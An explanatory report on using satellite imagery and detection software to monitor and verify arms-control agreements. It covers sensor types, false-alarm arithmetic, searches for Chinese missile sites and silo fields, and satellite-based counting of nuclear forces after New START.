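# Machine Analysis of Satellite Imagery for Verifying International Agreements, Including on AI

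## What satellites see and how software reads their images

Satellite imagery lets governments, international agencies and private researchers check whether a state is keeping an agreement. An analyst, or increasingly a program working under one, compares images of a missile field, a reactor, a port or a data center with what the state promised. Satellite verification is as old as strategic arms control. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences and missile launchers without any provision for inspectors. Each side relied on "national technical means", a state's own satellites and other remote ways of watching.

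Both governments kept their pictures secret. Public images began in the same year with Landsat-1, an American civilian satellite with pixels 80 metres across, and the commercial satellite IKONOS reduced pixel size to one metre in 1999, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, set up its own imagery unit in 2001.

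According to *Lens* (2026), a paper on searching image archives, the main constraint is now querying satellite images rather than collecting them, and software does much of the initial analysis. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using these images as one element in verifying future agreements on AI, because the largest AI models run in big buildings with visible power and cooling equipment.

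People often use "monitoring" and "verification" interchangeably. Satellites and software do the monitoring, which means collecting evidence about what a state is doing. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping an agreement, and the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgment at the political level.

### Sunlight, radar and heat

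Optical satellites record reflected sunlight. *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of image. Panchromatic images capture one band of light and look black and white, while multispectral images capture several bands, sometimes including ones the eye cannot see, such as near infrared. Panchromatic sensors are usually sharper. On WorldView-3, an American commercial satellite, a panchromatic pixel covers a patch of ground 31 cm wide, compared with 1.24 m for a multispectral pixel. The sharp colour pictures in newspapers and on Google Earth generally combine the two.

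The great advantage of optical images is that anyone can make some sense of them, but the view from above is misleading. A camera pointing straight down shows no walls, and a dome looks like a disc, so analysts rely heavily on shadows. Pabian (2015) points out in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* that the St. Louis Arch, viewed from almost directly overhead, would be nearly impossible to identify without its shadow. Optical sensors also cannot see the ground through cloud or smoke, or in darkness.

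Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through most cloud. The sharpest commercial ones resolve details of about 25 to 30 cm, in scenes roughly five kilometres wide. Radar images have no colour and take separate training to read. Brightness depends on a surface's shape, roughness and material, so a steel ship stands out on calm water, while a sign painted on a roof does not show.

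Thermal imagery maps the heat that surfaces give off, which can hint at whether a plant is running. *Eyes on U* (Liu, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019) applied it to uranium mines and mills, where freshly dumped waste is often hotter than the pond around it and ore-crushing machinery warms up in use. The paper also describes how thermal images can mislead. At a mine near Fuzhou in China, a steep south-facing hillside looked hot because the sun had heated it. Sheet metal looks colder than it is, and drifting columns of hot air can produce a signal where the ground temperature is uniform.

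Thermal pixels have also been very large. Those from recent Landsat satellites are 100 metres across, each covering an area bigger than a football pitch. On 30 March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has thermal pixels as small as 3.5 metres. The satellite's predecessor failed six months after launch. Even with better sensors, software that searches thermal images unaided shows only early promise, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), because states deliberately hide the signatures of nuclear work.

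### Resolution and revisit time

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The American imagery community grades pictures on a scale from 0 to 9 by the tasks an analyst can perform with them, and the Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* page reproduces the 1990s lists of those tasks. The scale uses the smallest distance at which two objects still look separate. That distance is wider than one pixel, and is roughly two pixels as a rule of thumb. The table applies this rule to four common pixel widths and takes its examples from the matching steps of the scale.

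| Pixel width | Smallest separation, roughly | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 m | A medium-sized port; runways as distinct from taxiways at a large airfield |
| 3 m | 6 m | Large hangars and factories; a Soviet-designed SA-5 air-defence site, from its road pattern |
| 50 cm | 1 m | A mobile missile launcher as distinct from its support vans, if no camouflage covers them |
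| 30 cm | 60 cm | The spare tyre on a medium-sized truck; one model of small helicopter as distinct from another |

According to the Federation of American Scientists, satellite images become useful for studying data centers at a resolution of 50 cm, which is fine enough to show substations, rows of backup generators and the large fans on cooling towers. Seeing the smaller fans on air-cooled chillers requires a resolution finer than 30 cm.

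Revisit time, the interval between two images of the same place, trades off against resolution. Sentinel-2, a European programme that provides free images, covers the globe every five days at 10 m because each pass takes in a wide strip. WorldView-3 photographs a strip only 13 km wide, so its operator has to point it at chosen places. Commercial fleets of small satellites photograph the whole planet daily at resolutions between those of Sentinel-2 and WorldView-3. Finer resolution also produces more data. One square kilometre takes 10,000 pixels at 10 m and four million at 50 cm.

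Commercial satellite images cost from around $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging 500,000 square kilometres once, roughly the area of Spain, would cost about $7.5 million.

How much revisit time matters depends on the target. A reactor building takes years to build, so one image a month is plenty. A missile launcher that leaves its shed for an hour may never be outside when a satellite passes over. Clouds also lengthen the wait for a usable optical image. Where they hide the ground on two passes out of three, an optical system that revisits every five days gets a clear view only about every fifteen days.

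### From a picture to a list of suspects

Software is most useful when nobody knows where to look. The usual search follows a fixed sequence of steps, and a 2017 search for missile sites in southeastern China used most of them.

The program first cuts the imagery into tiles, because a full WorldView-3 strip is over 40,000 pixels across, far more than an image-recognition network can process at once. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) used tiles 299 pixels on a side, with pixels one metre wide, so each tile covered a square about 300 m on a side. Tiles normally overlap a little so that a site on a border isn't split between two tiles.

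A detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled examples with and without the target, then gives every tile a score, typically between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and any tile that scores above it becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more real sites but also produces more false alarms. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a search of 119,000 square kilometres for fracking wells that took two hours and found 3,200. A search for aircraft across Crimea, using sharper imagery, took twelve hours. Doubling the number of processors halves the time.

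One large site may trigger alerts in several neighbouring tiles, so the program merges alerts that lie close together and ranks the results. The ranking can use more than the score. The missile-site study, for example, trained separate detectors for missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of launchers, then combined their outputs by location. A location with several of these is a better candidate than one with a single truck-shaped object.

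A person then checks the ranked list, which is easier than scanning empty terrain. In the search-and-rescue effort behind *SaRNet* (2021), one group of volunteers marked possible targets in image tiles and another checked the marks against older imagery. The organisers had the impression that checking was less tiring, but they did not measure it.

Analysts then examine whatever remains more closely, using a method called tipping and cueing. They use a cheap, coarse image to pick out a site, then search the archives for a detailed image or order a new one. The Federation of American Scientists used both kinds of image in its study of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free Sentinel-2 image from October 2024 showed a new perimeter with a dark line inside it, and a sharper image from a month later showed that the line was a road under construction.

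### Looking for what has changed

A detector finds only the kinds of object that somebody has labelled in advance. Change detection does not need predefined object types, because the program compares images of one place over time and marks what has changed. This suits checking whether a state has started building something at a known site.

Most of the work is making the images comparable. The program corrects them for terrain and viewing angle and aligns them, because a shift of a single pixel can make roof edges look like new construction. It also evens out differences in brightness and masks cloud, cloud shadow and snow. It then compares the images, either pixel by pixel or with a neural network trained to distinguish construction from ripening crops and parked cars. A sensible rule is to wait until a change has persisted through several satellite passes before raising an alert. The German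 Federal Foreign Office envisages such alerts for monitoring nuclear facilities, with an analyst evaluating each flagged change.

Since about 2019, researchers have also built general models that are not tied to one target. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes how developers first train a large network on unlabelled images, for instance by hiding patches of a picture and having the network fill them in. A user then adds a small task-specific part and trains it on a modest set of labelled examples. This is useful for verification because nobody has thousands of pictures of secret enrichment plants. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and Pasquarella, 2025) released its network's numerical summary of the whole land surface for each year from 2017 to 2024, and *Lens* lets an analyst click on one example and retrieve everything nearby that resembles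 it, with no training. It is unclear which model is best. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers and found 47 cases in which results for the same model on the same test differed by five points or more between papers. *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) ran 100 models through identical tests. Those trained on satellite data did best on multispectral images, while those trained on everyday photographs were competitive at classifying ordinary colour images and on sharp pictures.

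### Why a good detector gives mostly false alerts

A detector's recall is the share of real targets that it finds, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are real targets. People tend to assume that a detector with high recall also has high precision.

Suppose a detector searches one million tiles, 20 of which contain a real site. If each tile is 300 metres wide, the search covers about 90,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Portugal. With a recall of 95%, the detector finds 19 of the 20 sites. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the 999,980 empty tiles, which makes about 1,000 false alerts. Of its 1,019 alerts, 19 are real, a precision of 1.9%.

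In general:

precision = (recall × real sites) ÷ (recall × real sites + false-alarm rate × empty tiles)

When targets are rare, precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. Raising recall to 100% lifts precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold lifts it to 16%. Overall accuracy is useless here, because a program that never raised an alert would be right on 99.998% of the tiles.

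Published scores can mislead for the same reason. The missile-site study used training data with about four empty tiles for every tile with a target for some of its detectors. The detector from the example would have a precision of 99.6% on a sample with that mix, but in the field there are 50,000 empty tiles for every tile with a target.

False alarms can be reduced by checking each flagged place again with a method that makes different mistakes. Suppose a check against a radar image keeps 90% of the real sites and 5% of the false ones, and a person's check of a sharp optical image then keeps 95% of the remaining real sites and 2% of the remaining false ones. Together, the two checks keep about 86% of the real sites and 0.1% of the false ones. These rates are invented, but any reasonable choice would also remove a much larger share of the false sites than of the real ones.

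| Stage | Real sites left | False alerts left | Precision | Share of the 20 sites still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% | 95% |
| After the radar check | 17.1 | 50 | 25% | 86% |
| After the analyst | 16.2 | 1 | 94% | 81% |

Filtering the candidates before buying high-resolution images saves money. A recent image of that kind costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so imaging all 1,019 places would cost over $300,000 even at $300 each. Only 67 places remain after the radar check. However, each stage discards a few real sites, and later stages cannot recover them.

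The calculation also assumes that the checks fail independently. If 200 of the 1,000 false alerts are buildings that resemble the target as closely in radar images as in optical ones, all 200 pass the second stage, and precision there is under 7%. A well-made decoy is designed to pass both checks.

Developers measure recall on sites they already know about, but a state that hides a facility has every reason to make it look different from those. A recall of 95% on known sites is therefore a poor guide to the chance of finding an undeclared facility, meaning one that a state has not reported although an agreement requires it to.

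### Why an alert is not yet a breach

Trained people also misread sharp pictures, and Pabian collected several cases. Analysts suspected that a plant in northeastern Syria housed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, until a German journalist interviewed the engineer who had built it and the evidence pointed to a cotton-spinning mill. A large round foundation near Shiraz in Iran had some features of a reactor base in its early stages, but it was the foundation of a 30-storey cylindrical hotel. A magazine once printed a picture of a livestock pen and identified it as the site of India's 1998 nuclear test.

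In the first two cases, the correction came from interviews, local photographs and construction websites rather than from the imagery. Analysts therefore grade their findings with words such as "possible" and "probable". Pabian warns that readers will treat any finding without such a label as certain.

An analyst can identify a facility correctly and still not know whether it is running. Krawec's example is the CFR-600, a Chinese reactor of a type that produces more plutonium than it consumes. At an ordinary power plant, an analyst might look for a plume of steam. The CFR-600 is cooled by liquid sodium and is unlikely to show a plume, so the absence of one does not mean that it is idle. Krawec inferred from other signs, chiefly water flowing out of the site, that at least one unit was running.

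A real missile launcher breaches an agreement only if it exceeds a limit, stands in a forbidden place or was left out of a required declaration. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written in 2011 for the US Congress, divides verification into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. The detection sequence belongs to monitoring and analysis. During evaluation, political leaders decide whether ambiguous activity breaks the terms and whether it is serious enough to act on. The American test for an "effectively verifiable" treaty has been whether the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, which tolerates some small undetected cheating.

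In the resolution stage, one government presents its evidence to the other and hears its explanation. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that success in settling such disputes often depended more on politics than on technical questions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from it that governments should raise concerns early and, where possible, in private, because public accusations make each side less willing to change its position. This advice was easier to follow when only governments had satellite images.

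## Searching China for missile sites

In the summer of 2021, private analysts in the United States published the locations of two missile silo fields under construction in northern China, and a US Air Force institute published a third. The Chinese government had announced none of them. The analysts knew from an earlier find what a silo under construction looks like from above, and they found the new ones by searching commercial satellite images. Four years earlier, a group at the University of Missouri had used a neural network to search another part of China for missile sites, with people checking its alerts.

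Both searches were monitoring rather than verification, because China has rejected limits on its nuclear forces, so it broke no agreement by building the silos, and the Missouri group was testing a method. But any agreement that limits a kind of site needs a way to find unreported sites, and these two searches are a good test of when that is possible.

### A neural network on the coast opposite Taiwan

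Surface-to-air missiles shoot down aircraft, and armed forces tend to lay out their launch sites in similar ways. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical site as four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post. A road often connects the pads, earth banks often surround them, and a ramp raises the radar above nearby clutter.

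The group checked each entry in an open list of missile sites around the world against a satellite image and ended up with 2,570 valid sites. It dropped 361 of these because their launch pads did not fit inside the 256-metre square it used for each example. The detector's training data and test scores therefore exclude the largest sites.

For the search itself, the group trained only on the 94 sites in China outside the search area. It paired each site with four squares of ground five kilometres to the north, south, east and west, for 376 examples of similar terrain without missiles. Because 94 pictures are very few for a large network, the group started from a network already trained on everyday photographs and made 9,504 versions of every picture by shifting, mirroring and rotating it and by removing the colour.

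A detector trained on sites from all over the world reached an average accuracy of 96.4% on sites it had not seen, while the detector trained on Chinese sites reached 98.2% with less than a twentieth of the examples. Marcum and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese sites being more alike, and suggest that using a separate detector for each country may work well.

The test was too small to measure the false alarm rate, though. The detector classified 99.7% of the 376 empty squares correctly, which means it made about one mistake. The search area contained almost 20 million squares.

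That area consisted of ten blocks of land along the south-eastern coast, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. The group left out 5,120 square kilometres of mostly rural land because the available images were too coarse, and searched the remaining 88,640 at a resolution of one metre. The program cut the images into squares 256 metres wide, each overlapping the next by three quarters, and kept only those that the detector scored at 99% or higher. This left 9,278 alerts, about one for every 2,100 squares.

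### Grouping the alerts

Because the squares overlapped so much, a real site normally triggered several alerts close together, while a chance resemblance might trigger only one. The grouping step made use of this difference:

1. The program raised the score of each alert according to the other alerts within 150 metres, giving near ones more weight than distant ones.
2. It moved every alert towards the centre of its neighbours, again and again, until the alerts had practically stopped moving.
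3. It treated all the alerts that ended up in one place as a single candidate and added up their scores.
4. It discarded candidates that consisted of a single alert, and ranked the rest by total score.

The software produced 2,079 candidates covering 136 square kilometres, or 0.15% of the land searched. They included 15 of the 16 real sites in the search area, so the software's precision was 0.7%. False alarms were unevenly spread, and one of the ten blocks had 494 candidates but only one real site.

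The grouping step dropped the sixteenth site. The detector had scored it at 99.999%, but only one square triggered a detection, so the program discarded it as a stray and left it off the list that people worked from.

### Forty-two minutes against sixty hours

Two groups then looked for the same sites. Three students, each with several hundred hours of experience with satellite images, searched the whole area by eye. Six others saw only the software's candidates, one at a time on a web page, and pressed a key to accept or reject each.

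| Searchers | Method | Average time | Real sites found, out of 16 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three students with some imagery experience | Whole area by eye | 59.9 hours | 15, 14 and 12 | 95% |
| Four people with no imagery experience | Software's list | 42 minutes | 15, 15, 14 and 11 | 95% |
| Two people with at least 1,000 hours' experience | Software's list | 43 minutes | 15 and 15 | 100% |

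The novices with the list did as well as the more experienced students without the list. The two experts did better than both groups, but one of them, Davis, was a co-author who had prepared the training materials, so his score is not an independent result.

Press reports reduced this to 45 minutes against 60 hours, which is about right for the time people spent. IBTimes UK also reported that the software found 90 sites across 55,923 square miles, but the paper has 16 sites. It seems to have got the area by multiplying 90,000 square kilometres by the factor for converting kilometres to miles, which doesn't work for areas. The correct area is about 34,000 square miles.

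Marcum and colleagues calculate that the search with software was 81 times faster, after deducting the time that the students spent on land the software skipped. This ratio excludes computing time. Scanning the images took about 13 hours on four graphics processors, not including the time needed to cut up the images, and preparing and training the detector took about 23 hours. The saving in human time matters most to an agency that is short of analysts, but the method would be too slow for one that wanted an answer the same afternoon.

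The fast review also led to mistakes. The novices spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate, and one novice rejected four candidates that were real sites.

Of the 16 real sites, 14 were on the public list beforehand, and all three students who searched by eye found the same two new ones. The software's list also included both, even though one has its launch pads in a half-circle facing Taiwan, a layout that no other Chinese site in the collection shares. This agreement makes it unlikely that the area contained many more ordinary sites. However, the people and the software were looking for the same pattern in the same kind of picture, so they could all have missed a disguised site.

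A site on the list does not necessarily have missiles. The launchers are vehicles that crews move between sites or park under cover, and Marcum and colleagues counted any place with a recognisable arrangement of pads, whether or not it was active.

### Cutting the list

The same laboratory searched the same stretch of coast again in 2020 for *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*. A newer network cut the candidates from 2,079 to 354 and kept all 16 real sites. The group then ran additional detectors for the parts of a site over each candidate and trained a small network to combine their outputs.

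| Version of the search | Candidates | Real sites among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 detector | 2,079 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 2020 detector | 354 | 16 | 4.5% |
| 2020, with the additional detectors, best version that kept every site | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| 2020, with the additional detectors, best overall balance | 26 | 15 | 58% |

At the novices' pace, a person could check 55 candidates in about a minute. Even at a full minute each, checking them all would take less than an hour.

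The results in the last two rows are probably too good, because the group tried more than 200 combinations of detectors and methods and reported the ones that did best on these 16 sites. With so few sites, some combinations will do well by luck, and only a search of a new area would show how much of the gain is real. The 2017 paper reports 9,278 alerts from the original detector, but the 2020 paper reports 93,000. If the 2017 number is right, the new network reduced the alerts about 4.5-fold, not 44-fold. The reduction in candidates does not depend on which number is right.

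### The silo fields of 2021

The discovery of the silos began when Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists saw a short clip of a military exercise on a Chinese state television channel. He matched it to satellite images and located a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, describes how China was building new types of silo there under inflatable domes, like the ones that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the work from satellites.

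Decker Eveleth, then a fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, had been mapping the bases of China's missile force with his colleague Jeffrey Lewis. He looked for more of these shelters and found them near the city of Yumen, in the western desert. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120 silos under construction for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), most about three kilometres from their nearest neighbours. Trenches, presumably for cables, connected each possible launch control centre to ten silos. A few images from before the shelters went up showed a round pit.

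They used images from Planet, an American company whose small satellites photograph most places almost every day at a resolution of three metres. Sharper images would have been less useful at this stage. One high-resolution scene covers about 30 square miles and the field spreads over roughly 700, so covering it once would take more than 20 scenes, and nobody would have known where to point the camera. Three-metre resolution was enough because the shelters are large. The common type covers 4,125 square metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* (2021), so it fills about 460 pixels in a Planet image and about 40 even in a Sentinel-2 image.

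Two more fields were reported soon after the one at Yumen. On 26 July the Federation of American Scientists announced a field of 110 silos near Hami, which Korda had found. On 12 August the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published a field near Hanggin Banner, in Inner Mongolia. Lee (2021), in *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, had recognised it in Sentinel-2 images because it resembled the other construction sites. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (2021) reported that it had at least 29 silos, 13 of them covered by domes. Korda estimates that the three fields could hold 320 silos, more than twice as many as Russia operates.

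People did this work by eye. Cipriani, writing for the institute that houses the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes Eveleth as scouring commercial images and quotes Lewis praising his "clever search strategy". The Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), a reprint of a Washington Post story, adds that the search took weeks. None of the discoverers' accounts mentions a trained detector. The tip from Jilantai made the search feasible by giving the searchers a particular shape to look for elsewhere.

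Searching by eye also led to mistakes. Lewis and Eveleth first told journalists that construction at Yumen began after February 2021. When they went back through older images, they found they had overlooked work dating from March 2020.

The Washington Times (2021) quoted an American admiral who described two fields with nearly 120 silos each and encouraged anyone who enjoyed looking at satellite images of China to "keep looking". Construction provided better evidence that the sites held silos. By late 2021 crews had taken the shelters off more than 40 sites, exposing what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with access roads that had wide turns for missile trucks. At Jilantai, one image appeared to show crews loading a missile. The Federation of American Scientists still called the sites "suspected" or "probable" silos because China had not confirmed what they were.

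China has been reluctant to do so. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025) finds this puzzling, since a project of that size was certain to be seen. The images also could not show how many missiles China intended for the silos. Lewis leaned strongly towards the view that China would move a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker would not know which to hit. Eveleth looked at the same images and was neutral.

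### Why both targets suited a search

In both cases the builders had used much the same design from site to site. The Missouri detector did almost as well on black-and-white pictures as on colour ones, which suggests that it relied on the shape and arrangement of the pads. *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos* (Warrick, 2021) reported 119 nearly identical construction sites at Yumen.

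Even when missile sites follow a standard layout, other structures can resemble them. The Federation of American Scientists found another place in northern China where structures stood in a similar pattern, though closer together. Sharper images showed that they were wind turbines.

Both kinds of site also require a lot of earthmoving, which nobody can undo quickly. The shelters over the silos stayed up for months while satellites passed almost daily. They hid the details of the silos, but a row of identical domes in a desert was far easier to notice than a row of holes would have been.

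Empty terrain helped in the search for silos, because the desert around Yumen contained little else that could be mistaken for a dome. The 2017 software searched China's south-eastern coast, which is crowded with towns, roads and factories. This may be one reason why it produced over 2,000 false candidates.

Software would have struggled to make the 2021 discovery unaided, because it needs examples to learn from. In early 2021 analysts knew of only one large group of domes, which covered about ten possible silos at Jilantai. Once analysts had found the first new field, they had more than a hundred examples, and a dome detector would have been a reasonable way to check the rest of the country.

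A search by eye has a different weakness, which matters more for verification. The Missouri group could report how much land it had covered and which sites it had missed, whereas the analysts who found the silos published maps of what they found but no record of the ground they had examined without finding anything. The Federation of American Scientists noted that no other dome fields of that size had come to light in China, but also warned against confirmation bias, particularly if there were further sites that nobody had spotted. Verifying a cap on the number of silos would require someone to vouch that there were no others.

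### Sites without a standard look

Most facilities that a verifier would want to find are less uniform than missile sites. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has worked on recognising nuclear facilities, with the long-term aim of finding undeclared ones. *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure* (Elliott, 2022) presented a network that sorts pictures into reactors, hydroelectric dams, gas power plants and electrical substations. The group started with 338 known reactors and ended up with 242 usable sites. The network recognised 98% of the reactors and mistook most of the rest for dams or substations.

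The score is good, but the task was much easier than a search. Every picture showed one of four kinds of large installation, and the reactors were all well known. In a real search, how often substations are mistaken for reactors would matter more, because any country has far more substations than reactors. Elliott listed "Looks can be deceiving" among the field's known problems and described the results as encouraging but in need of rigorous testing.

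Reactors are easier to recognise than the plants that process uranium or make fuel, which come in many shapes. *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* points out that this variety makes it harder to use building detectors, which researchers have mostly applied to cities. Han, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, took up this problem in South Korea. They trained a network on images of well-known nuclear complexes and an open dataset to outline every artificial structure, then tested it on nuclear sites in images from other sources. It picked out most of the structures they wanted, with some false positives. This saves an analyst from tracing buildings at a site already under watch, but it doesn't show what a building is for or where to look for unknown sites.

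Detecting changes instead of objects does not solve the problem either. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* describes a commercial change-detection program that worked as designed but was of little help to nonproliferation analysts, because it was built to answer a different question from theirs. Sorting land by use, such as farming or building, is closer to what they need, but the same use can look very different from one region to the next.

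North Korea's missile bases are a particularly hard case. The Washington think tank CSIS estimates in *Undeclared North Korea* (2025) that the country has about 15 to 20 missile bases and related storage and support sites that it has never declared. The base at Yongnim runs along a valley among tree-covered mountains. It includes a checkpoint, housing, drive-through missile shelters and underground facilities, but much of the rest of the land is forest or small farms, and there is no ring of pads that a detector could learn to recognise.

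The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Eveleth found the silos, noticed a different pattern in North Korea, which often hides missile sites at the ends of new mountain roads. Its analysts worked with Planet and the data-analysis company OmniSci to search for this kind of setting rather than for buildings. They combined a monthly map of new roads, which Planet's software produced at a resolution of five metres, with data on elevation, slope and position in the landscape. They had fewer than 20 known sites, so instead of training a detector, an analyst worked out the typical values at those sites and searched all of North Korea for places that matched.

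This produced hundreds of possible sites for the center to examine. They are closer to the Missouri group's 2,079 candidates before anyone had checked them than to a discovery, which is how OmniSci presented them, because a new road into the mountains may lead to a mine, a dam or a logging camp. The method will miss any base that uses an old road, but it can still be worthwhile because a few hundred places are few enough to photograph regularly.

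Newer software needs fewer examples. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the company Synthetaic searched Planet's archive for it, starting with only a hand-drawn sketch of how it might look from above. It first found the balloon over South Carolina, then tracked it back across the Pacific, including in an image of the Philippine Sea from 20 January. Such a search still requires knowing roughly what the target looks like, and tracking the balloon also relied on wind models to narrow down where to look.

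A state can also change what its sites look like. The War Zone's *Mysterious Rectangle ‘Silos’ Spotted At Sprawling Chinese Missile Test Base* (2026) reported a new pattern of hardened rectangular structures with retractable roofs at a base in Inner Mongolia that played a key role in the silo programme. If China builds these elsewhere, a detector trained on the 2021 domes will not find them.

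## Counting nuclear forces without inspectors

The analysts who found China's new silos in 2021 had no list of places to check. Verifying a treaty that limits nuclear forces also involves the simpler job of counting weapons at bases that both sides have declared. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with their own satellites for about fifteen years before the first inspectors arrived. Russia and the United States are back in that position because New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

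### Why the first agreements limited launchers

The two agreements of 1972 were the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons, known as SALT I. SALT I limited launchers, meaning missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines, because satellites could count them. A silo takes a lot of digging and stays where it is. A missile submarine is built in one of a few known shipyards and has to return to port. But a missile can be stored in any large warehouse, and a warhead, a cone about as tall as a person, is hidden under the missile's nose.

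SALT I therefore did not limit warheads, and both sides spent the 1970s fitting several to each missile. SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with this through a counting rule. If a side had tested a type of launcher with multiple-warhead missiles, every launcher of that type counted as holding such a missile.

Counting weapons from orbit works only if each side leaves them in view. Each party to the ABM Treaty promised in Article XII "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" of the other, and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. SALT I contained the same promises, and New START kept them in similar form. None of these treaties defined national technical means, so neither side had to reveal what its satellites could do.

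The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both sides observed it until 1986. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) takes it as a model for a new agreement without inspectors. Neither SALT agreement provided for short-notice inspections, though the paper says both did. Their absence makes SALT II a stronger precedent for such an agreement.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* explained. A large radar deep inside the country could guide interceptors towards incoming warheads and so form part of the nationwide defence the treaty banned.

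In July 1983 an American satellite photographed such a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, almost 3,000 miles from the north-eastern border. Builders had been working on it for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. In January 1984 the US government formally accused Moscow of violating the treaty. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

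The treaty restricted where a radar could stand and which way it could face, and satellites could see both, though no photograph could settle what this radar was for. Soviet officials privately agreed with the Americans. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, which George Washington University has published, the arms control official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He also noted that the Americans were disputing the space-tracking explanation.

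The public saw the radar in April 1987, when Jane's Defence Weekly printed a picture from a Swedish company that sold satellite images. Soviet builders stopped work in October 1988. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted on 23 October 1989 that the radar was a "clear violation", and by May 1990 crews were taking it apart, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

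Analysts can seldom check a satellite finding against the other side's files, but in this case the files confirm it. The Americans also found the radar before it was working, which meets their test of detecting a violation in time to respond. However, they missed a pair of buildings at least ten storeys tall for years, and the Soviet government took another six years to admit what the buildings were. Satellites now pass far more often, but this has not made governments quicker to admit violations.

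### What inspectors added, and what went with them

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. It was the first treaty that let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the host showed them its front section with a cover over the warheads, which they counted by the bumps in the cover. Every missile, launcher and bomber carried a unique tag. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and told each other when weapons moved or changed status.

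Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and ended the data exchanges and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two sides had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

### Weapons on display

Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, published their replacement plan in November 2025. They argue that Russia will not accept regular inspections soon, so a new agreement should make better use of satellites. National technical means require only that the other side does not interfere, but under their "cooperative technical means" it would also make its weapons easier to observe remotely.

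The 1991 START treaty let each side ask the other to park its mobile launchers in the open, where satellites could see them. In the early 1990s, the United States also cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces out for Soviet and then Russian satellites to photograph.

The plan would keep New START's limits, restart the data exchanges and notifications, renew the promise of non-interference, and add the displays. It could be a treaty or a political commitment, which would not need ratification.

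The inspecting side picks a silo and a time window in which one of its satellites will pass over, and the host opens its door. The same procedure works for the hatches of a submarine in port. The satellite image must show whether the launcher holds a missile, because New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it held one.

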